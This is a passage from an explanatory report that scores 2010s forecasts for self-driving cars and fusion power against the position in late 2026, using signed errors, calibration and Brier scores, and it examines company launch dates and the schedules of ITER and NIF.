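# How the technology forecasts of the 2010s turned out: quantum computing, self-driving cars, fusion, blockchain and AI

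## What was forecast in the 2010s and how a forecast is scored

Between about 2010 and 2018, companies, scientists, executives and commentators predicted when self-driving cars, fusion power, blockchain, quantum computing and artificial intelligence (AI) would reach various milestones. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with the position in late 2026. The sections below cover company launch dates and project schedules first, then surveys and expert estimates, then individuals and tournaments with published scores. Later sections compare which reference classes and wordings did well and discuss how much weight AI forecasts deserve now.

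### The five technologies around 2015

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and read the road. In its "Hype Cycle", an annual chart of excitement about new technologies, the research firm Gartner (2015) moved autonomous vehicles to the peak. It reported that every major carmaker had them on its near-term roadmap, but called the technology embryonic. *2020 vision*, a look back by the technology magazine ITPro shortly before 2020, says that carmakers such as Honda and Toyota had been promising self-driving on motorways by 2020 and in cities by 2025 or later.

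Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the sun. The nearer goal was net fusion energy (Q above 1), meaning that the reaction releases more energy than the equipment delivers to the fuel. Reaching that goal is still far from producing net electricity, because a power plant also has to run its own machinery and loses much of the heat when it generates electricity.

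A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Each participant holds a copy, and software groups new entries into blocks and links each block to the earlier ones with cryptography, so tampering with one copy shows up when it is compared with the others. The design came from the digital currency Bitcoin in 2008, but by December 2015 *Distributed Ledger Technology*, a report by the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, was proposing it for taxes, benefits, passports, land registries and supply chains.

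A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which follow the rules of quantum mechanics, and could in principle solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer. Physical qubits are noisy, so a useful machine needs logical qubits, which are error-corrected units built from many physical ones. People hoped quantum computers would simulate molecules and materials better. They also worried that the machines would break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, and breaking it became the usual test of a large machine.

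AI in 2015 mostly meant machine learning, in which a program learns a task such as recognising speech from examples. Gartner put machine learning on the same chart, near virtual personal assistants and natural-language question answering. Researchers also had a much larger goal, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which a 2016 survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

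### What makes a forecast checkable

Checking a forecast requires a date and resolution criteria, meaning a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Judging the forecaster's confidence as well as the direction of the guess also requires a probability. Few forecasts of the 2010s included all three.

Forecasts are often worded too vaguely to score. Luke Muehlhauser looked for old long-range forecasts to score for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found few he could use. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) explains that a 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to judge, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody specified what accuracy counts as reliable. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score if the data are missing.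 Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the population sources that Muehlhauser's contractors found had no figures for that exact year.

This problem is particularly bad in AI. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues argued in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that a forecast target needs to be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation, and that most AI forecasts had aimed at general machine intelligence, which had no agreed measure. Their counterexample is chess, which has a rating scale that everybody accepts. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

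A forecast that gives a date without a probability is also hard to score. As Muehlhauser points out, if half of a person's predictions come true, that is a fine result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. "By 2020" might mean the year by which the forecaster thought the event as likely as not, the earliest year it could happen, or a deadline for the engineers. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an OTexts textbook, defines a forecast as an attempt to predict as accurately as possible, a goal as what one would like to happen, and a plan as the set of actions meant to make the forecast and the goal match. A company's launch date can be any of the three. Missing a goal is weaker evidence of bad judgement than missing a forecast, though customers and investors who relied on the date were let down either way.

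Round-number dates also tend to be less exact. The futurist Will Higham told ITPro that "by 2025" is safer to say than "in 2024" because it is vaguer. So an error of a year or two on a date like 2020 or 2025 probably carries little information.

### Signed error, calibration and the Brier score

The natural measure for a forecast that gives only a date is the signed error, which is the actual date minus the forecast date, in years. If someone in 2014 expected a product in 2018 and it arrived in 2021, the signed error is +3. A negative error means the event came early. The horizon, the time from making the forecast to the date it refers to, is four years in this example. Being three years late is a much worse miss on a four-year horizon than on a twenty-year one. Averaging signed errors can mislead because +6 and −6 cancel to zero.

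Signed errors can be used to test for bias even when forecasts include no probabilities. If forecasters give dates by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened, about half of the events should come early and half late. A long list of errors that are nearly all positive, meaning the events came late, suggests that the forecasters were optimistic or that their dates were really goals.

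Researchers sometimes count hits instead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a 2013 study in which Fye and colleagues checked forecasts that each named a year. They judged 38 to 39% successful at horizons of up to ten years and 14% at eleven years or more. But a hit rate depends on how close a forecast must be to count as a hit, and it gives forecasters no credit for stating their uncertainty.

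Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In the classic definition, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur. A single forecast of 30% can't be well or badly calibrated by itself, and neither can a list of dates without probabilities. Most forecasts of the 2010s can therefore be early or late but not, in the strict sense, calibrated or miscalibrated.

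The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Take ten events, three of which happen, and some forecasters who each give the same probability to all ten:

| Probability given to every event | Squared gap for each of the 3 that happened | Squared gap for each of the 7 that did not | Brier score |
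|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The enthusiast who says 80% for every event scores worst, much worse than someone who says 50% for everything and so claims to know nothing. The sceptic who rules out every event is right seven times in ten but still scores worse than the forecaster who says 30%.

The scores in the table follow a short formula. If a fraction *p* of the events happen and the forecaster gives every event a probability of *q*, the score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². With *p* at 0.3, the first term is 0.21, which nobody who gives all ten events the same number can avoid. The second term comes from being wrong about the overall frequency. For the enthusiast it is (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25, which brings the total to 0.46. The best choice of *q* is always *p*, so a forecaster gains nothing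 by stating a number he doesn't believe. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks under older schemes by hedging, and he proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to remove that incentive.

Brier's own example uses the same numbers, with rain on three occasions out of ten. He added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and a constant 30% scores 0.42, double the figure in the table. The real forecaster in his example, who varied the probability from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. That better score comes from skill at telling wet occasions from dry ones, which a constant forecast cannot show even when it is perfectly calibrated.

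Brier scores can be compared only when they are for the same questions, because anyone can get a good score by predicting something easy, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser lists the lack of a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated laypeople on the same questions, among the main reasons people can learn so little from old forecasting exercises.

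### Capability and deployment

A forecast can refer to a capability milestone, which is the first demonstration that something can be done, or a deployment milestone, which is a stated level of real use, such as a number of cities, a number of customers or a market share. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a forecast came true if they have different kinds of milestone in mind.

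Suppose that in 2015 an engineer forecasts "laundry-folding robots by 2020". In 2019 a laboratory films a robot folding a mixed basket of clothes without help, and in 2026 about forty hotels own one. If the engineer meant that a robot would be able to fold laundry, the forecast came true a year early. If the engineer meant that one hotel in ten would have such a robot, the forecast is six years late and still far from coming true. The wording allows both readings, so whoever scores the forecast can decide the result by choosing one.

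Some forecasters of the period gave separate dates for when a technology would be achieved and when it would be put to use. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) ran a large expert survey, and its report, *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (2015), gives a year for each topic's "technological realization" and a year for its "real-world implementation". The experts expected an artificial uterus to be realized in 2030 and implemented in 2040. They gave 2027 and 2035 for a group of new theoretical models of computation that includes quantum computing, and 2025 for both stages of software development methods that leave fewer than one bug per million lines of code. The expected gap ranged from nothing to about a decade, depending on the topic.

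One reason for the gap is that developers learn what to fix when people use a technology. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in slides that technical change has three stages, invention, innovation and diffusion, and that each has its own speed limits. He gives self-driving as a case in which the loop between adoption and improvement took decades.

Even among deployment measures, the choice of measure affects how a forecast scores. According to ITPro, Deloitte expected the 3D-printing market to top $8 billion by 2020, and the market stood at about $7 billion shortly before then. Gartner expected 6.7 million printers to be sold by 2020, but about half a million were sold in the latest year on record. The boom nearly arrived on schedule in revenue but fell far short in the number of printers sold.

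### Pending events and biased samples

Some events forecast in the 2010s still haven't happened, so the errors in those forecasts can't be calculated exactly. If a company promised a product for 2020 and it doesn't exist at the end of 2026, the promise has failed, even if the product arrives later. But the signed error is only known to be at least +6 years. Leaving such cases out of the average would remove the worst misses.

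A subtler version affects forecasts whose deadlines are still to come. These can be scored early only if the event has already happened, so a sample of "resolved" forecasts contains too many events that came surprisingly early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. When Lehmann scored the forecasts partway through, they looked systematically too low. They looked right only once every deadline had passed.

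The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann examined 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on the forecasting platform Metaculus by August 2024 and found 35 with deadlines after that date. Including these 35, which were 1.7% of the sample, raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to score only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, whether or not the event has already occurred. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) also excluded 35 Metaculus events for this reason. It warns against sorting questions by how long the events actually took, since that separates early surprises from late ones and brings the bias back. Dropping overdue events and counting early arrivals both make technology look faster relative to the forecasts than it was.

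Collections of past forecasts are biased by how people choose them. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible list old predictions that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list the famous blunders. Magazine writers covering the missed promises of 2020 have every reason to pick striking failures such as flying cars. Such lists show that a kind of error is possible, but not how common it is, because they leave out the dull forecasts that turned out about right. It is safer to choose the set of forecasts before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every answer in a survey or every prediction that one person published in a given year.

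This objection also applies to the choice of five technologies. Four of them appear in some form on Gartner's 2015 list (blockchain as cryptocurrencies), and Gartner chose the entries from more than 2,000 technologies, partly for "particularly high levels of interest". Fusion is not on the list, though it was also the subject of many promises. Technologies attract that interest because people expect a lot from them soon, so their forecast dates are probably earlier than those for technologies that nobody was excited about. Accuracy also varies by field. Kott and Perconti cite a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, in which about 80% of those on computers and communication proved correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

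Five technologies are also a very small sample. If one of them had arrived on time, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of on-time arrivals would run from under 1% to about 70%, and that calculation assumes the five were drawn at random, which they were not. Any lessons must come mostly from the many separate forecasts about each technology and from larger sets of past technologies.

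## Company launch dates for self-driving cars

Carmakers and technology companies named specific years for self-driving cars, so their forecasts are easier to check than most, but it can be hard to tell what they had promised. A driverless service gives rides to the public with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Engineers also use a scale from the standards body SAE International. On that scale, a level 4 car drives itself without human backup in certain places or conditions, and a level 5 car could do so anywhere.

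### What the companies promised

In September 2012, California's governor came to Google to sign the state's driverless-car law, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted when the public would get the cars. The Mountain View Voice (2012), a local newspaper, quoted him as saying "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. He expected Google employees to test the cars within a year and the public to get them several years later. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that at the same event Brin predicted commercial availability within a decade. His forecast was therefore by about 2017 according to the first report and by 2022 according to the second.

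According to Fortune (2015), reporters asked Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, in October 2015 when people could buy a self-driving car, and he indicated about four years. His son was 12, and Californians can get a licence at 16. "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license," Urmson said.

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, said in 2015 that a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the United States by 2018. In October 2016 he brought the date forward to the end of 2017, for a drive from Los Angeles to New York. The car would make the trip "without the need for a single touch" on the wheel (News Sniffer, *Elon Musk says fully self-driving Tesla cars already being built*). He said every new Tesla already had the hardware for level 5, but that validating the software and getting approval from regulators would take some time (Fortune,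 2016). In spring 2017 he was still saying "November or December of this year" (BGR, *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself*). By March 2019 the drive hadn't happened, and Musk was giving 2020 as the date for cars that needed no driver intervention (Business Insider, 2019). A month later he told investors that "next year for sure" Tesla would have "over a million robo taxis on the road" (Inverse, *Tesla Autonomy Day*).

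In August 2016, Ford said it would have a "high-volume" level 4 vehicle in commercial operation in 2021, for ride-hailing or ride-sharing, according to The Machinist. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and that sales to consumers would come later. Other companies had also named 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. BMW was one of them. Nissan had named 2020 in 2013, and General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that its subsidiary Cruise would launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019.

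Google turned its self-driving car project into a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In March 2018 Waymo announced that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for its service in the first two years of production, or by about 2022, and that a fleet of that size could serve a million trips a day.

The table compares these promises with the position in late 2026. "At least" marks an event that still hasn't happened.

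| Who and when | Claim | Date promised | Outcome by late 2026 | Signed error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | People can experience driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | +3 |
| Brin, same event, other report | Driverless cars commercially available | 2022 | Available as a taxi since 2020, not on general sale | −2 as a taxi, at least +4 as a car to buy |
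| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Driver-assistance systems only | At least +6 |
| Urmson, October 2015 | A self-driving car to buy | 2019 | Not on general sale | At least +7 |
| BMW, July 2016 | Fully automated driving in series production | 2021 | Limited motorway automation, with the driver as backup | At least +5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume level 4 car in ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | At least +5 |
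| Musk, October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without touching the wheel | End of 2017 | Missed; an owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast trip in December 2025 | About +8 |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise sold driverless rides in San Francisco from June 2022; GM stopped funding them in December 2024 | +3 for first paid rides, at least +7 for scale |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars for its service | About 2022 | About 4,000 vehicles in all | At least +4 |
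| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 | At least +6 |

Only one launch came earlier than forecast, and only on the looser of two readings of a remark that two reporters heard differently. The errors were also large relative to how far ahead the companies were forecasting. GM expected to launch in two years but took nearly five to sell its first driverless rides.

Some of these were goals more than forecasts, and Urmson himself used the word "goal." Musk said "for sure," which is harder to excuse as a goal.

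The list is also not a fair sample of what the industry believed. According to Fortune's 2015 article, most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. Their estimate was more accurate than Urmson's but got less publicity. Honda's and Toyota's promises of motorway self-driving for 2020 also came closer than most in the table. In March 2021, about a year late, Honda began leasing 100 cars in Japan that could take over driving in slow motorway traffic, a narrow version of what it had promised.

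### From one ride to a service

Google gave the first driverless ride in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas. If Brin meant in 2012 that somebody outside the company would experience the technology, his forecast came true two years early. The public service in Phoenix followed in 2020, and growth was slow even then. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and had passed 200 million by August 2026. By February 2026 it had given 20 million rides, about 15 million of them in 2025, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

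Waymo is now the largest operator in the United States, running in 15 cities by Hong's count, or 13 metropolitan areas if neighbouring cities count as one. The best figures on use come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which collects quarterly data from operators. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used this data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. But the third-quarter total was 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the second quarter.

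Estimates of national totals are rougher. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimated about four million rides a month across all cities, starting from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. That figure looks too high, because Hubbard's data for July and August come to only about 1.25 million a month for all of California. Herger also reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that puts a little over half the fleet in California. Scaling up the September rides by that share gives a national total of under three million a month.

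In the same breakdown, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have about two-thirds of the cars. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each at the start of September.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, and had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that a pause in freeway driving may have left them poorly distributed, but can't tell which from the data.

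Freeways are the clearest limit. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas. The company stopped them in May 2026 after safety incidents and began bringing them back at the end of July. On November 5 three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because such incursions kept recurring. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market and said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

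Tesla is far behind Waymo but growing quickly. It began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a supervisor, and had more than 1,300 vehicles by December 2026, Kothari reports. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where it operates with no safety monitor in the car, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). The company claims 10 million autonomous miles but hasn't said whether that includes supervised ones. The unsupervised total was one million in September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, so most of the 10 million were probably supervised.

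Many of the other companies developing self-driving cars in the 2010s have stopped. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and Lyft did the same in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and Apple dropped its car project in 2024. GM's Cruise came close to being a real competitor to Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended its permits within weeks. GM gave up on the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion. Amazon's Zoox still operates, in smaller areas than Waymo.

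### Do remote helpers count?

Waymo's cars have nobody in the driver's seat, but people elsewhere help them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that companies in the 2010s promised taxis that would drive themselves without this help. He lists three groups of people behind a Waymo ride. Customer agents talk to passengers. A second team can give the car instructions, for example to ignore a dead traffic light during a power cut, or to turn left when it is stuck trying to turn right. Gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open.

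Waymo responds that remote workers advise and the software drives. A worker responds to a request from the car, which does all the steering and braking and can reject the advice. SAE's 2021 definitions also distinguish "remote assistance", meaning information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip, from remote driving, in which a distant person operates the vehicle. A car that gets occasional advice can therefore still be level 4.

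The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether "driverless" refers to who controls the car at a given moment or to whether the whole operation can do without people. In the California data, Waymo recorded 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles or so. That count may exclude advice to cars that are still moving, but somebody who steps in once in 200 miles isn't driving in the ordinary sense. The rate per mile was the same in both quarters, though, so the total help Waymo needs grows with the miles it drives. That supports Brooks on labour, which matters a great deal to anyone who forecast very cheap rides.

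Companies that used the same word have relied on very different amounts of human help. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Neither measure matches California's count exactly, but Cruise evidently relied on people much more than Waymo does now.

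Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because those robots also get human help from any worker in the warehouse, who can take hold of one and redirect it.

For scoring, Brooks relaxes his own definition. He counts a Waymo-style service but excludes any service with a safety driver in a front seat, and most regulators and reporters use the same cutoff. The stricter definition wouldn't improve any company's score. Brin's +3 would become at least +9, and GM's first paid rides would no longer count.

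### What outsiders expected

Consultants and analysts usually forecast a deployment milestone, the share of sales or travel that self-driving cars will reach by a given year. Most of those years are still in the future.

In 2015 the research service BI Intelligence forecast that about 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. It counted cars that steer, accelerate and brake with limited driver interaction. Millions of cars with lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control meet that definition, so the forecast was roughly right about driver assistance. But many readers would have taken the headline to mean driverless cars, and for those the forecast was too high by a factor of many thousands.

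The consultancy McKinsey forecast in 2016 that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. It is too early to check this forecast, and because 15% is only an upper limit, a lower share would not show that it was too high.

In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), James Arbib and Tony Seba of the think tank RethinkX predicted that within ten years of regulatory approval, which they expected around 2020, fleets of autonomous electric taxis would provide 95% of the passenger miles that Americans travel by car. They argued that a shared electric taxi would run for most of the day, so a ride would cost a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as owning a new car, and households would stop buying cars.

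The forecast has until 2030, but by a rough estimate driverless cars cover only about one in every 20,000 miles driven in the United States. Waymo's cars carried passengers for about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Doubling that to allow for other states and operators, and multiplying by four for a full year, gives about 140 million miles, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of five, the share would have to grow several thousandfold in four years for the forecast to come true. However, the forecast depends on the date of "regulatory approval", and American states approved driverless cars at different times, so there is no single date to count from.

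Todd Litman, a transport analyst at the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, was a well-known sceptic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, a paper he updated through the 2010s, he based his forecasts on earlier car technologies such as automatic transmissions and airbags, which had spread slowly through the fleet because new features start out expensive and cars last well over a decade. He expected autonomous vehicles to make up 2% to 5% of new sales in the 2020s and 20% to 40% in the 2030s, with most travel becoming autonomous only around the 2050s.

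Litman was much closer than RethinkX, but so far his forecast also looks optimistic. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, and 2% of that is 320,000. Waymo and Tesla together have about 5,300 robotaxis in service. The futurist Tom Cheesewright made a safer forecast shortly before 2020, when he told ITPro that nobody would be buying a self-driving car for seven or eight years, of which seven have now passed.

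### Why the dates slipped

Rare situations were part of the problem. A car can handle ordinary traffic for thousands of miles and still fail when a traffic light loses power or a lane closes for roadworks. Engineers can't list every such case beforehand, so they find many of them by driving. Waymo was still having trouble with construction zones in November 2026, after more than 200 million miles.

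Because fatal crashes are rare, proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes a long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car exactly that dangerous would have a chance of about e^(−*rn*) of covering *n* miles without a death, where *r* is the death rate per mile. To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, *n* has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes *n* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

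When Brin spoke in 2012, Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles, about a thousandth of that distance. No company that named 2020 or 2021 as its launch date could have proved by then, from death rates, that its cars were safe. Companies can use more common events instead, as Waymo does. California recorded 201 collisions for Waymo's cars in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's claim alongside the state's hazard finding. Both can be true, because a low average crash rate doesn't show that the cars have stopped making a particular dangerous mistake.

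Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis depended on a software update turning customers' cars into taxis almost all at once. The services that exist have grown city by city. Waymo opened in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa earlier in 2026 but only let everyone there hail a ride on October 14, according to its announcement *From the road* (2026). Two weeks later it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Each area needs local testing, cars, depots and staff, so service could not spread from the first ride in Austin as quickly as software does.

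The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though other businesses contribute to both figures. A company without a rich parent company or patient lenders probably could not have kept going this long.

Regulation also contributed to the missed dates, and Musk had named it in advance as a separate hurdle. It clearly affects the pace in California, where Waymo needed the state's approval in August 2026 to expand across 18 counties. But regulation can't be the main explanation. If it were, Texas, Florida and Arizona, which put few obstacles in the way, should have had large services around 2020. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, but Tesla had no robotaxi service there until 2025, and Ford never launched at all.

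### What a launch date can show

Each company had an audience to persuade when it gave its date. Google was lobbying for driverless-car laws when Brin spoke at the signing of one. Ford announced its 2021 car along with stakes in or partnerships with four start-ups and a plan to double its team in Silicon Valley, where it had to compete with technology companies for engineers. The live audience's response was "strangely unenthusiastic", according to *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Alexander, 2016). Musk promised the million robotaxis at an investor event held amid growing doubts about Tesla's production goals and losses, according to *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019). GM gave its 2019 date to investors, and six months later the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise.

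The executives may have been sincere. Ford and GM spent billions of dollars, which suggests that they believed in at least some version of the plan. Optimism and self-interest can both lead executives to announce earlier dates, and the date alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Missing a date seems to have done them little harm. News reports were already noting Musk's slipped timetables in 2016, and in November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him that includes a target of one million robotaxis, the number he had promised for 2020.

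A launch date is decent evidence that a company is working on a product and intends to spend money on it, but it is better to treat it as the earliest date the product could plausibly arrive. Dates for expanding a service that already works may deserve more trust, though the evidence is thin and mixed. Brooks reports that Waymo said it would double its five major cities to ten in 2026, and it has done so. In February Waymo also said that its new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, but by late October it had added fewer than half that many.

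Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, partly with money from a $5 billion loan, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). To do so, it would have to add more than 1,100 cars a month. If it succeeds, the fleet it announced with Jaguar in 2018 will have arrived about five years late.

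## Project schedules and start-up promises for fusion power

Governments publish schedules for the fusion machines they pay for and revise them in public, so readers can trace how the forecast for a single event changed. Company promises are more scattered, and many early ones survive only in press interviews.

Most of the machines fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which no solid wall can hold. A tokamak holds it with magnets in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Laser machines instead crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. No machine has produced net electricity. *Nuclear fusion* (Evroux, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, noted that researchers had not yet fully mastered the controlled, sustained reaction that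 a power plant would need.

### ITER

ITER is a very large tokamak that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in the south of France. Its designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it will not generate electricity. The usual schedule milestone is "first plasma", when the machine first makes any plasma, years before it produces much fusion power.

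The table gives the dates from successive plans, rounded to whole years. The 2020 date comes from ITER's January 2013 announcement, *Bringing fusion electricity to the grid*.

| Plan made in | First plasma promised for | Years ahead | Delay per calendar year since the previous plan | Signed error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – | At least +10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 0.75 | At least +7 |
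| 2013 | 2020 | 7 | 0.33 | At least +6 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 1.67 | At least +1 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 1.13 | Not yet due |

Between 2006 and 2024, ITER's planned date for first plasma slipped from 2016 to 2034. That 18-year delay matched the time that had passed, so first plasma was still expected to be ten years away in 2024, as it had been in 2006.

The 2034 date isn't quite comparable with the others. Under the 2016 plan, first plasma would have been a brief, low-power test in a half-finished machine, followed by years of further assembly. In 2024 the managers dropped that test and chose to start in 2034 with a more complete machine. A better comparison is the start of deuterium-tritium operation, when ITER would begin to release large amounts of fusion power. That date was 2027 in the 2010 plan, 2035 in the 2016 plan and 2039 in the 2024 plan. It slipped 12 years over a 14-year period,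 or 0.86 years per year.

If a finish date recedes by *s* years in each calendar year, the time remaining shrinks by only 1 − *s* years, so a project with *R* years left needs *R*/(1 − *s*) years to finish. At *s* = 0.86, the 15 years that remained in 2024 would take about a century. That is not a reliable forecast, because workers kept installing parts while the date receded and the number of parts is finite. But the published first-plasma dates gave outsiders very little information, since always guessing "about nine years from now" would have matched every plan in the table to within two years.

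ITER has kept to its 2024 plan so far. Workers installed the sixth of the nine modules that form the plasma chamber almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that the last of Europe's chamber sections was complete by October. The seventh module went in on November 25 and 26, and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

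This is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence that ITER will start operating in 2034. The 2016 plan also seemed on track for years. In 2021 ITER's managers estimated that about three-quarters of the work needed for first plasma was done, and in 2024 they moved the start of operation back by nine years.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, aims 192 laser beams at a target that holds a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel. In 1997, a National Academy of Sciences panel defined ignition as a reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. When engineers finished the laser in 2009, the US Department of Energy planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. NIF achieved it on December 5, 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the reaction released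 3.15 megajoules. The signed error is +10 years for a forecast made about three years ahead.

The score depends on the panel's definition. In 2013 NIF researchers had already got more energy out than the fuel absorbed, though the fuel absorbed only a small part of the laser energy. By that measure the error would be about +1. Even the 2022 shot returned only about 1% of the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity that the lasers drew. The definition was on record before the result, so nobody had to choose among these measures afterwards.

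Based on its simulations, the laboratory expected its early designs to ignite, but the capsules collapsed unevenly, and shell material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Researchers spent the next decade changing the capsule, its container and the laser pulse. In 2016 reviewers at the Energy Department's nuclear security agency questioned whether the laser could ever reach ignition in its existing form. It did so six years later, so this official pessimism was wrong as well.

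### What the companies promised

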